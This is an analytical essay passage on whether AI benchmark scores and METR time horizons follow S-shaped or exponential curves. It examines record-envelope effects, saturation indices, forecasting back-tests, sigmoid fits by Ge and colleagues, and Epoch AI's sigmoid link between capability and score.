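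*One Capability or Many?* (2026) compares the two shapes without relying on records. It combines scores from many benchmarks into a few underlying factors and relates the largest one to release date. A logistic curve fits slightly better than a straight line, accounting for 50.5% of the variation compared with 47.7%. Both leave about half of the variation unexplained, probably because developers release weak and strong models in the same month.

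### How tracking records shapes the curve

A frontier envelope removes that scatter by ignoring every model that fails to beat the previous best. This is useful for tracking what AI can do at a given date, but an envelope can never fall, so scores would appear to plateau even if newer models got worse. Each point also depends on a single model, which is why Zhang and colleagues used a high percentile instead.

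Luck alone can produce a curve of record scores that flattens. Suppose every new model would score 90% on average, but individual results vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the first five results will be about 92.3% on average, the best of 20 about 93.7%, and the best of 50 about 94.5%. The record rises quickly and then slowly, like the upper half of an S, even though all the models are equally good.

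The fit also depends on how researchers sample the envelope. Krakauer has MMLU scores for 30 models but only seven envelope points, so the fit appears to include only the models that set records. A year without a new record then contributes no points, and the fit misses part of the plateau that would distinguish an S from a line. Recording the best score every month would instead give that year 12 identical points, and a statistical test that treated them as independent would greatly overstate the evidence for flattening.

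*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which measures how often eight leading AI developers improve their own best scores, leaves out results on MMLU, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard after the last frontier record on each. This suits that purpose, because scores at the ceiling reveal little about the pace of new releases, but the shortened records are missing the top of any S-curve. The typical time between a developer's successive best scores was between 2.6 and 4.8 months, depending on the kind of benchmark. A benchmark that is climbed in 1.7 years will therefore get only about four to eight record scores from each developer.

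### Growth, stagnation and bursts

Records for a much larger set of benchmarks show several different shapes. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. They kept records with at least five entries spanning at least a year, which left 1,079 trajectories from 654 benchmarks. An algorithm then grouped the trajectories by shape:

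| Shape of the record | Trajectories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then little or no improvement | 378 | 35% |
| Little improvement, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

None of these groups shows a complete S-curve, but each resembles part of one. Continuous growth could be the middle, early growth followed by a plateau could be the upper half, and a late burst could be the lower half. A benchmark that researchers adopted late or abandoned early would show only part of the curve. The results are therefore compatible with either S-curves on every benchmark or three unrelated kinds of progress.

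A plateau can also have causes unrelated to the test's ceiling. Ott and colleagues mention stalled technology and lack of interest among researchers. Lack of interest was probably common, because only about half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from three or more dates. While nobody is trying to beat the record, it stays flat on a plot against time, whereas a plot against compute would have a gap.

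Their data predate today's general-purpose language models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies 60 text benchmarks, most of which appear in the reports that developers publish with new models. It calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are bunched together well below that level, it calls the benchmark stagnant, and a new type of model may end the stagnation.

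To measure this, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the uncertainty in the gap, a ratio they call R. Their index is e^(-R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. We would expect a much larger difference if benchmarks followed similar S-curves after release, so this is evidence against a common timetable. Each benchmark could still follow its own S-curve, because benchmarks start at different difficulties. A test that is almost solved when it is released can saturate in months, while scores on a harder one can stay near the floor for years.

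The index is also an indirect guide to a benchmark's position on its curve, because it measures how close the top models' scores are to each other. A test on which they all scored 30% could count as highly saturated. The result also depends on an unusual uncertainty formula, in which Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. For a test with 400 questions and top scores of 90% and 85%, this formula gives an index of 0.79, which counts as high saturation, while the ordinary formula gives 0.01. Their ranking of the benchmarks changed little when they switched formulas, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, so the count of 29 is much less reliable than the ranking.

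### Forecasting scores from release dates

If scores follow logistic curves in time, forecasters should be able to predict them from dates. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried this for the best models available at each date, using two methods. The first fits a sigmoid directly to date and score. The second uses a straight line to predict a model's general capability from its release date, then a sigmoid to convert that capability to a score.

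They used two measures of capability. One was the first principal component of other benchmark scores, similar to the main component that Ruan and colleagues found. The other was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two answers and pick the better one. Unlike a benchmark score, an Elo rating has no ceiling, so it can keep rising as long as new models beat older ones. Among frontier models, both measures rose almost linearly with release date, and the line accounted for at least 91% of the variation.

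For the back-test, Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted the curves to the earliest group and predicted the second, then fitted them to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for frontier models over six benchmarks, in percentage points. For comparison, it includes the same methods applied to training compute.

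| Method | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid fitted directly | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through first principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The intermediate step improved forecasts made from dates, possibly because the second step was fitted to all the models, while the direct fit used only the few that had set records. But the improvement is not evidence about the shape of the curve. A sigmoid of a linear function is still a sigmoid, so all three methods in the left column assume that scores are logistic in time and differ only in how they estimate the parameters. Pimpale and colleagues did not compare them with a straight line from date to score. Some of the test periods were also as short as two months, which is too short to show whether the assumed shape is wrong.

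Their forecasts for January 2026 are a more demanding test. They covered three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (real software problems), Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks). A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a human expert, and higher scores are possible. One set of forecasts assumed a simple agent program, and another assumed the best programs developers had built around their models. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best results at the end of 2025.

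| Benchmark | Forecast, simple agent | Forecast, best agents | Best actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The best-agent forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The RE-Bench forecast was far too low, but it assumed little effort to get the best out of the models, and the actual result comes from only five of the seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues expected the RE-Bench score to reach 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. It did so about a year early, which is within the interval, but the interval is too wide for this to be much of a test of the forecast.

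They had warned that their forecasts might be too cautious, because they fitted the curves mostly to models built before developers began training models to reason at length. This could explain the errors on Cybench and RE-Bench, but not the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. Other forecasters also overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score. The median forecast in a survey of 421 people was 88%, and Epoch AI reports that some of them expected a quick climb along the "steep part of the s-curve". *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, had predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, while AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the best actual score at 74.5%.

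A ceiling below 100% may have contributed. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that a perfect score was possible, but Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that many of the tasks models often fail have tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, however, estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% and found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so flawed questions alone would not have stopped the score at 81%.

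### ARC-AGI-2 and other recent benchmarks

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 95.0% in September 2026, covering almost the whole range. If the best score followed a logistic curve over time, its logit would increase by the same amount every month.

| Date | Best score | Logit | Monthly increase since the previous row |
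|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3.0% | -3.5 | |
| February 2026 | 84.6% | 1.7 | 0.58 |
| July 2026 | 92.5% | 2.5 | 0.16 |
| September 2026 | 95.0% | 2.9 | 0.22 |

The increase was more than three times as fast before February 2026 as in the five months after it. A line through the first two points would predict 99.0% in July and 99.7% in September. A line through the February and September scores, extended backwards, would give 53% for May 2025, when the best model scored 3.0%. The scores start low, climb steeply and then flatten, so they loosely follow an S, but they do not fit a logistic curve from 0% to 100%.

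Assuming a lower ceiling would change the logits but would not make them rise at a steady pace. Even with a ceiling barely above 95%, the lowest these scores allow, the logit would rise only half as fast between February and July as it had before. A Gompertz curve does somewhat better because it approaches its ceiling more slowly, but it would also require progress to slow to less than half its earlier pace from February to July. A logistic curve with a steady pace therefore describes these scores poorly, though four points are too few to rule out every smooth S-curve, particularly with none between May 2025 and February 2026.

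New methods are the most likely reason. A change that suits a particular kind of problem can add several years' worth of ordinary progress at once, and the next improvement may be much smaller. In an earlier example from Epoch AI's figures, the best score on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, was 2.0% at the end of 2024. It rose to 24% when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, then reached 40.7% by the end of 2025. The logit rose by 2.7 with o3 and by only 0.8 over the following year. Differences in how testers ran the models may explain part of the jump, but the contrast is very large. Krakauer also found that a general measure of performance on five benchmarks began rising faster around mid-2024, which he links to models that reason before answering.

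The systems that set records also differ in how much compute they use on each question. A developer may set one record with a system that tries many solutions, and the next with one that uses less compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that on most benchmarks, newer models score higher at the largest amounts of compute tested. They also tend to start succeeding with less compute. A plot of scores against release date doesn't show how much compute each system used per question, so a jump between two points can come from better models, more compute per question, or both. Developers may also start training on similar problems once a benchmark becomes well known. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that this can raise scores without any increase in compute.

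Other recent benchmarks show rapid gains but not whole curves. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that success on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, and that frontier models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in a single year. Both gains fit the middle of an S-curve, but they fit a straight line equally well because each compares only a starting score and a final one.

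The flat start may never appear in the data if a test's creators choose questions that current models can partly answer. For *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which tests knowledge of Taiwan, researchers chose questions in August 2026 so that models would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, the best of 108 models scored 91.6%. Some of these models came out after the researchers had fixed the questions, so the record began near the middle of the scale and approached the top within about two months. The lower half of the curve, if there was one, would come from models released before the benchmark existed. Testing those models now would fill in the missing part and allow all models to be compared on the same questions under the same conditions.

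## Can a partly observed S-curve predict what comes next?

A fitted curve is most useful to forecasters while scores are still low, but the data at that stage contain almost no information about where an S-curve will level off.

### Early scores and the ceiling

With a floor of zero, a ceiling K and a midpoint m, the logistic formula becomes

$$s(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-b(t-m)}}$$

where t is time or the logarithm of compute. Well before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the curve is approximately

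$$s(t) \approx K e^{-bm}\, e^{bt}$$

The early part of the curve is approximately exponential growth at rate b. The ceiling K and the midpoint m affect it only through the product Ke^(-bm), so early scores are not enough to estimate either one separately. If the ceiling were twice as high and the midpoint came later by (ln 2)/b, the early part of the curve would look the same.

Suppose three successive models, one step apart, score 1%, 2% and 4% on a test. Logistic curves with ceilings of 100% and 30% can both pass exactly through the first and last scores.

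| Step | Observed score | Curve with a ceiling of 100% | Curve with a ceiling of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 2% | 2.01% | 2.04% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.00% | 4.00% |
| 3 | | 7.8% | 7.4% |
| 4 | | 14.7% | 12.2% |
| 5 | | 25.9% | 17.8% |
| 6 | | 41.5% | 22.6% |
| 7 | | 59.0% | 26.0% |

At step 1, the curves differ by less than 0.03 percentage points. For a score of 2%, a test would need about 280,000 questions to reduce the chance error to that size. Five steps after the last observed score, one curve predicts 59% and the other 26%.

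A forecaster can estimate the ceiling only from how much growth has slowed. On a logistic curve, the score's proportional growth rate is b(1 - s/K), where s is the score, K is the ceiling, and b is the rate when the score is near zero. At a score of 4%, this rate has fallen by 4% if the ceiling is 100% and by 13% if it is 30%, and noisy data would hide either drop. The rate halves only when the score reaches half the ceiling, so a forecaster can't estimate the ceiling well until scores have risen a good part of the way towards it.

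For an ordinary benchmark, forecasters can estimate the ceiling in advance from the share of faulty questions. Fixing the ceiling removes most of the ambiguity in the example, but the slope remains uncertain. If the test has 200 questions, a score of 1% means two right answers. If the first model had by luck got three right instead, a curve fitted through the first and last scores with a 100% ceiling would predict 34% at step 7. If it had got only one right, the curve would predict 89%. This helps explain why Owen's forecasts needed some models that had already begun to improve.

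An open-ended measure has no maximum score, so a forecaster who fits an S-curve to it must estimate the ceiling from the data. The best-known open-ended measure in AI is the time horizon.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR pays experts to do most of the tasks and times them. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, with human time on the horizontal axis, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

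METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that each has a clear goal that a computer can check. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do any two-hour job. It also doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, since models usually finish faster than people.

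*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the horizon as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. METR's 2025 paper found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since looked faster. A forum analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates it at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold before 2024.

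Part of this acceleration comes from a change of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced a larger task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The trend became steeper because the estimates fell for these older models and rose for the newer ones.

### A sigmoid fitted to time horizons

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, plotted by release date from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where the gain per month starts to shrink, fell on 6 June 2025. METR's own paper had put the inflection of such a curve far in the future. Only three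 of the 15 models came out after 6 June, so there was little direct evidence of slowing.

They also proposed a reason to expect a plateau. In their second model, the horizon h is a product of base capability and a boost from reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr)$$

Here d is the release date, b is base capability, and r is reasoning capability, which is zero for models that developers have not trained to reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much b and r each contribute. Both b and r follow logistic curves in time. According to this model, base models improved quickly and then slowed, while reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, kept the total growing. The fit puts the inflection point of base capability on 21 November 2024 and the inflection point of reasoning capability on 6 June 2026.

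Multiplying S-curves can produce growth that looks exponential for a long time, because a new component may start rising quickly as an old one levels off. Ge and colleagues prove this for a simplified model with any number of evenly spaced logistic components. If two components each start by growing at rate 1, their product initially grows at rate 2. Its growth rate drops to about 1 when the first levels off, and to zero when the second does.

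The theorem shows how separate advances can hide a coming plateau, but it does not reproduce the acceleration in METR's data, because the proportional growth rate in this simplified model can only fall. In the fitted model, the growth rate can rise because of the 1 inside the brackets. Reasoning adds little to the product while r is small, then raises the growth rate as r climbs.

### Minutes and logarithms

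Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error on the horizons. The square root of this figure gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | What it was fitted to | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Horizons in minutes | 27 | 5 |
| Base × reasoning, both sigmoid | Success on individual tasks | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 |
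| Base × reasoning, both splines | Success on individual tasks | 512 | 23 |
| Base × reasoning, both exponential | Success on individual tasks | 2,875 | 54 |

The single sigmoid has by far the lowest error in the table, but it is the only curve fitted to minimise that error. METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so its fit depends on how many times too high or too low the curve is. Measuring the error in minutes gives almost all the weight to the latest models. For example, a curve that put GPT-3.5 at 4 minutes instead of 30 seconds would be eight times too high, but its squared error in minutes would be the same as if it put GPT-5 at 133.5 minutes instead of the 137 METR measured. With logarithms, the squared error for GPT-3.5 would be over 6,000 times as large as the one for GPT-5.

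The sigmoid fit therefore depends mainly on the eight models from o1-preview onwards and barely on the older ones. The newer models' horizons rise roughly in a straight line when plotted in minutes, and an S-curve is almost straight around its inflection, so the best fit places the inflection among those models. On a logarithmic plot, the same horizons suggest steady exponential growth.

Logarithms suit these measurements better because the uncertainty is proportional to the size of the measurement. METR (2026) says its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which for GPT-5 would mean a range of about 70 to 270 minutes. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because their results share many of the same errors. Even so, the curve's typical miss of 5 minutes is much smaller than the noise in recent measurements, so its close fit is weak evidence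 that it has the right shape.

The model with two exponentials, in the last row of the table, reduces to METR's single exponential if γ₂ is close to zero. It could therefore have had an error of about 340 or less, but its error is 2,875 because it was fitted to task results instead. Ge and colleagues take the double sigmoid's low error as a sign that sigmoid growth is more plausible than exponential growth within their model. The table can't support this, because the fitting method alone can change the error of an exponential more than eightfold.

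They acknowledge that comparing curves with different fitting targets is unfair, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible. They say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not "to establish a rigorous forecast".

### The implied ceiling and later readings

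If we treat the single sigmoid as a forecast anyway, its inflection date of 6 June 2025 implies a ceiling of about 3.5 hours. A logistic curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection, so the ceiling is twice the horizon on that date. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread, lists METR's measurements of 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April, and about 113 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. A straight line between them gives about 105 minutes in early June, which is half of 3.5 hours.

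METR's next readings were higher. It measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, before the preprint came out. The 95% interval was wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Lee reports about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a measurement of at least 16 hours.

The two 2026 readings come from METR's newer task set, which gives higher horizons for recent models. GPT-5's horizon is 55% higher on the newer set, and raising the single sigmoid's ceiling by the same percentage brings it to 5.4 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is more than twice that, though its interval of 5 to 66 hours barely includes the adjusted ceiling. The estimate for Mythos Preview is about three times the adjusted ceiling. A plateau at the single sigmoid's ceiling is therefore very unlikely, but a logistic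 curve with a much higher ceiling is still possible.

METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic trend. It has seen no slowing, and small changes in data from the early part of a logistic curve can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings). A logistic curve with a high enough ceiling is practically the same as the exponential over the observed period and fits just as well, so METR's description of the logistic as "a poor fit" is too strong.

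### The predicted inflection in June 2026

The inflection that Ge and colleagues estimated for reasoning is harder to test. It lies more than six months after the last model in their data, so they extrapolated it from the lower half of a curve. It also applies only to the reasoning component, while METR measures the combined horizon.

METR's task set of early 2026 was too easy to show whether growth slowed that June. Lee explains that to measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can solve and harder ones that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. After an inflection, the horizon would gain fewer hours each month, but intervals as wide as 5 to 66 hours were too wide to show that change.

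Choices in the analysis also matter more as models fail fewer tasks. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered those horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. Such corrections can make growth appear to slow even if the models' answers have not changed.

Requiring more reliable success is a partial remedy. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and points out that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80%. An 80% horizon is shorter, so it stays within the range of task lengths for longer. But METR reads both horizons from the same fitted curve, so the 80% figure is not an independent measurement.

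METR has since added much longer tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a horizon of 12 hours in February would grow to about 45 hours, close to a 40-hour work week, by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

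Ge and colleagues' two-part model probably levels off well below this. Its projection matches METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. If the horizon starts at GPT-5's 137 minutes and doubles every seven months, it would reach nearly 7 hours by then. Reasoning would be about halfway to its limit, so its remaining growth could at most roughly double the total. If base capability had also nearly levelled off, the ceiling would be around 14 hours.

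A measurement of 40 hours is evidence against that ceiling, although it is second-hand and comes from a different task set. It does not establish when reasoning reached its inflection point. Establishing that would require testing several models from before and after June 2026 on the longer tasks, precisely enough to compare their gains.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the human completion times for the longer tasks are estimates. METR has used expert estimates before where it lacked reliable timings. If the estimates for long tasks were systematically too high, the horizon would appear to keep growing even if real progress had slowed.

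The update also tested models on work that a computer can't easily check. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The newest models' evaluation designs were "borderline above the bar", though, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. An exponential trend on checkable tasks therefore doesn't measure progress on work that requires judgement, which may follow a different curve.

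### Four trajectories through the same data

A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results up to December 2025 tested the identification problem more directly. It modelled task results, task difficulties and the trend over time together, rather than fitting a curve to finished horizon estimates, so uncertainty about each model's ability carried through to the forecasts. It also allowed tasks that take humans the same time to differ in difficulty.

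The reanalysis compared four shapes for the growth of ability. In the linear version, ability rises steadily and the horizon grows exponentially. In the fitted quadratic and power-law versions, the horizon grows faster than exponentially, and the saturating version levels off. All four predicted success on individual tasks about equally well, each with a Brier score of 0.067. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points. Adding METR's older models, back to GPT-2, reduced the largest difference to about 3 points.

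The saturating curve's forecasts almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the other three curves would eventually pass any task length. Those three still gave different dates. With growth faster than exponential, models would reach an 80% horizon of 125 years of human work in about 2030 or 2031. Exponential growth would delay this by roughly 1.7 years.

The reanalysis supports Ge and colleagues' more modest claim that data up to the end of 2025 could not rule out a plateau. Unlike their analysis, it doesn't rely on errors measured in minutes. But it doesn't support their finding that the inflection had already passed, because curves with no inflection explained the data just as well.

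Later readings raise the lowest plausible ceiling. If METR's data were precise enough to reveal a one-quarter drop in the growth rate and showed no such drop, the current horizon on a logistic curve would be less than a quarter of the ceiling. For a horizon of 40 hours, the ceiling would be above 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. An exponential trend that doubles every 3.6 months would reach that length in about seven months. The lack of slowing so far could not show whether growth beyond that point would follow a logistic curve or an exponential.

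### Forecasting from causes

A forecaster can also look for a reason growth should slow. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute. Developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it is a small part of the total, but after that the spending can grow only about as fast as their whole compute budget. Anyone with data on compute spending could check this mechanism before a slowdown appears in the horizons. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

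New sources of growth could offset such a limit. Ge and colleagues predict a plateau only if no further breakthrough arrives, and they leave it to others to judge whether one will. This makes their model hard to test, because if growth continues, a forecaster can explain it afterwards by adding a third component.

The use of AI in AI research may be speeding up progress. METR studied progress inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

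METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study. Outsiders can't easily check the reasoning because, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The estimate that progress has doubled in speed may be too high, since it relies on tasks that are easy to verify and compares recent progress with a period that may have been unusually slow.

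## Does the S-shape justify a sigmoid link between capability and score?

The best models approach the ceiling of most benchmarks within a few years, so measuring progress over a longer period requires a scale that outlasts any single test. Epoch AI builds such a scale by combining many benchmarks, using a link function that converts capability into an expected score on each one. Ho and colleagues chose a sigmoid for this function, partly because scores follow S-shaped curves in training compute and time.

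### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Their formula is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. Capability and difficulty share one scale, and the predicted score is 50% when they are equal. The slope reflects how widely the questions vary in difficulty. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, questions of similar difficulty make a test very sensitive over a narrow range of capability, while a varied mix spreads the sensitivity over a wide range but gives noisier results.

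Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations of model and benchmark. The missing scores are tolerable because models can be compared indirectly. An early model and a recent one may have no benchmark in common, but each may share some with the models released between them. To make these comparisons more reliable, the researchers dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

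The fitting program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty that discourages extreme values. The data alone cannot determine the scale, because the predictions stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by the same number, or if they all double and every slope halves. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. This leaves 253 numbers to estimate: 179 capabilities, 37 difficulties and 37 slopes.

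The resulting order of models looks sensible, but many other rising links would also produce a sensible order. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o has 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounts for 81% of the variation on average.

### The three grounds for a sigmoid

Ho and colleagues wanted the simplest workable model, in which a score rises in a straight line with capability unless the test is much too hard or too easy. Taken literally, this describes a clipped linear link, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. They chose a sigmoid instead because they expected scores to level off smoothly at both ends. They also argue that observed scores are roughly sigmoidal in compute and time, citing Owen's study.

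Smooth transitions are reasonable to expect because most tests include a few unusually easy and unusually hard questions, and a model doesn't go from always failing a question to always solving it at one exact capability. But many curves have smooth transitions, and the logistic is only the most familiar.

The observed S-shaped curves justify a sigmoid link between capability and score only if capability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. But Ho and colleagues say their method has the advantage of assuming no relation between capability and compute.

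One benchmark cannot identify the link, because we can rescale capability to make any increasing link fit the data perfectly. For example, Zhang and colleagues compared their sigmoid with a flexible spline, which they made by passing a rising curve through a logistic function. The spline could still follow almost any rising path, because the curve they started with could have almost any shape.

Several benchmarks together give better evidence for a sigmoid link than one does. Scores on an easy test flatten while scores on a harder one are still climbing. If both depend on the same capability, a slowdown in capability cannot explain the flattening, because it would also slow gains on the harder test. So the link for the easy test must flatten near the top. This is good evidence that the link has limits at both ends, but it doesn't show that the link is a sigmoid, because a straight line clipped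 at the minimum and maximum scores has the same limits.

### Comparing two benchmarks

Scores on two benchmarks can also test the exact shape of the link. Under a logistic link, the logit of each score is α(C - D). If we write this equation for benchmarks A and B and eliminate the shared capability C, we get

$$\operatorname{logit}(s_B) = \frac{\alpha_B}{\alpha_A}\,\operatorname{logit}(s_A) + \alpha_B\,(D_A - D_B)$$

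The logits of the two scores should therefore lie on a straight line across all models. Other links predict a straight line after a different transformation. With the clipped linear link, the scores themselves should lie on a line until one of them reaches 0% or 100%. The normal-curve link, another common choice, is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve and approaches its limits faster than the logistic.

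Suppose two benchmarks, A and B, have equal slopes, and a model that scores 50% on A scores 10% on B. The table shows the score each link predicts on B for other models.

| Score on A | Logistic link | Normal-curve link | Clipped linear link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 70% | 21% | 22% | 30% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 68% | 64% | 55% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 59% |

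At 90% on A, all three links predict exactly 50% on B. They agree because each link is symmetrical, so the step from 10% to 50% is as long as the step from 50% to 90%. The predictions differ most near the top. At 99% on A, the logistic and the clipped line give predictions for B that are 33 points apart.

Scores near the top are also the hardest to interpret. If the model's true level on A were 98% instead of 99%, the logistic link would predict 84% on B, almost the same as the normal-curve link predicts at 99%. On a 200-question test, the difference between 98% and 99% is two questions, which luck or a faulty answer key could easily explain. It is therefore easier to rule out a straight line than to distinguish one smooth S-curve from another.

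The links can give very different predictions from the same real scores. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists results on a mock AIME and on FrontierMath. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58% on the mock AIME and 3% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini scored 87% and 20%. If the line under each link is fitted through these two models' scores, then for a model that scores 99% on the mock AIME, the logistic link predicts 90% on FrontierMath, the normal-curve link 69% and the clipped line 27%. A group of models with high mock AIME scores would be a strong test of these predictions, but a single model would not settle the question because it might be unusually good at one kind of mathematics.

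### The sigmoid and the clipped line

Ho and colleagues compared the sigmoid with a clipped linear link on their full dataset. Both versions had 253 adjustable numbers.

| Link | Variation explained | Mean squared error | Typical error (points) | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 86.4% | 0.0098 | 9.9 | -6,490 |
| Clipped linear | 86.8% | 0.0095 | 9.7 | -6,472 |

The clipped line has slightly smaller errors, but the sigmoid's AIC is better by 18, which would normally count as strong evidence. AIC probably measures the fit to scores used to fit the model, while the other columns measure errors in predicting hidden scores. Ho and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which hides a tenth of the scores at a time and predicts them from the rest. With 1,324 scores and 253 parameters, the usual formula for AIC implies a mean squared error of about 0.0051 for both links, roughly half the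 error in the table.

On this reading, the sigmoid fits known scores slightly better and the clipped line predicts hidden scores slightly better, but neither advantage is important. The AIC gap of 18 comes from a squared error only about 1.4% lower, accumulated over 1,324 scores. AIC also treats the scores as independent, although a model trained heavily on mathematics will do unexpectedly well on several mathematics tests at once.

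We should expect the two links to fit almost equally well, because the difference between them is smaller than the noise in the data. With a well-chosen slope, a clipped line can stay within 6 percentage points of a logistic curve everywhere, while the typical error on hidden scores is almost 10 points.

The comparison does show that a sigmoid isn't needed to fit Epoch AI's data, and a reader who accepts the argument from simplicity could reasonably prefer the straight line. But two links with similar average errors can still give very different predictions for models near the floor or ceiling. Hiding scores at random mainly tests how well a link fills gaps among existing models and benchmarks. Hiding the newest models' scores on difficult benchmarks would be a harder test, because predicting them requires extrapolation.

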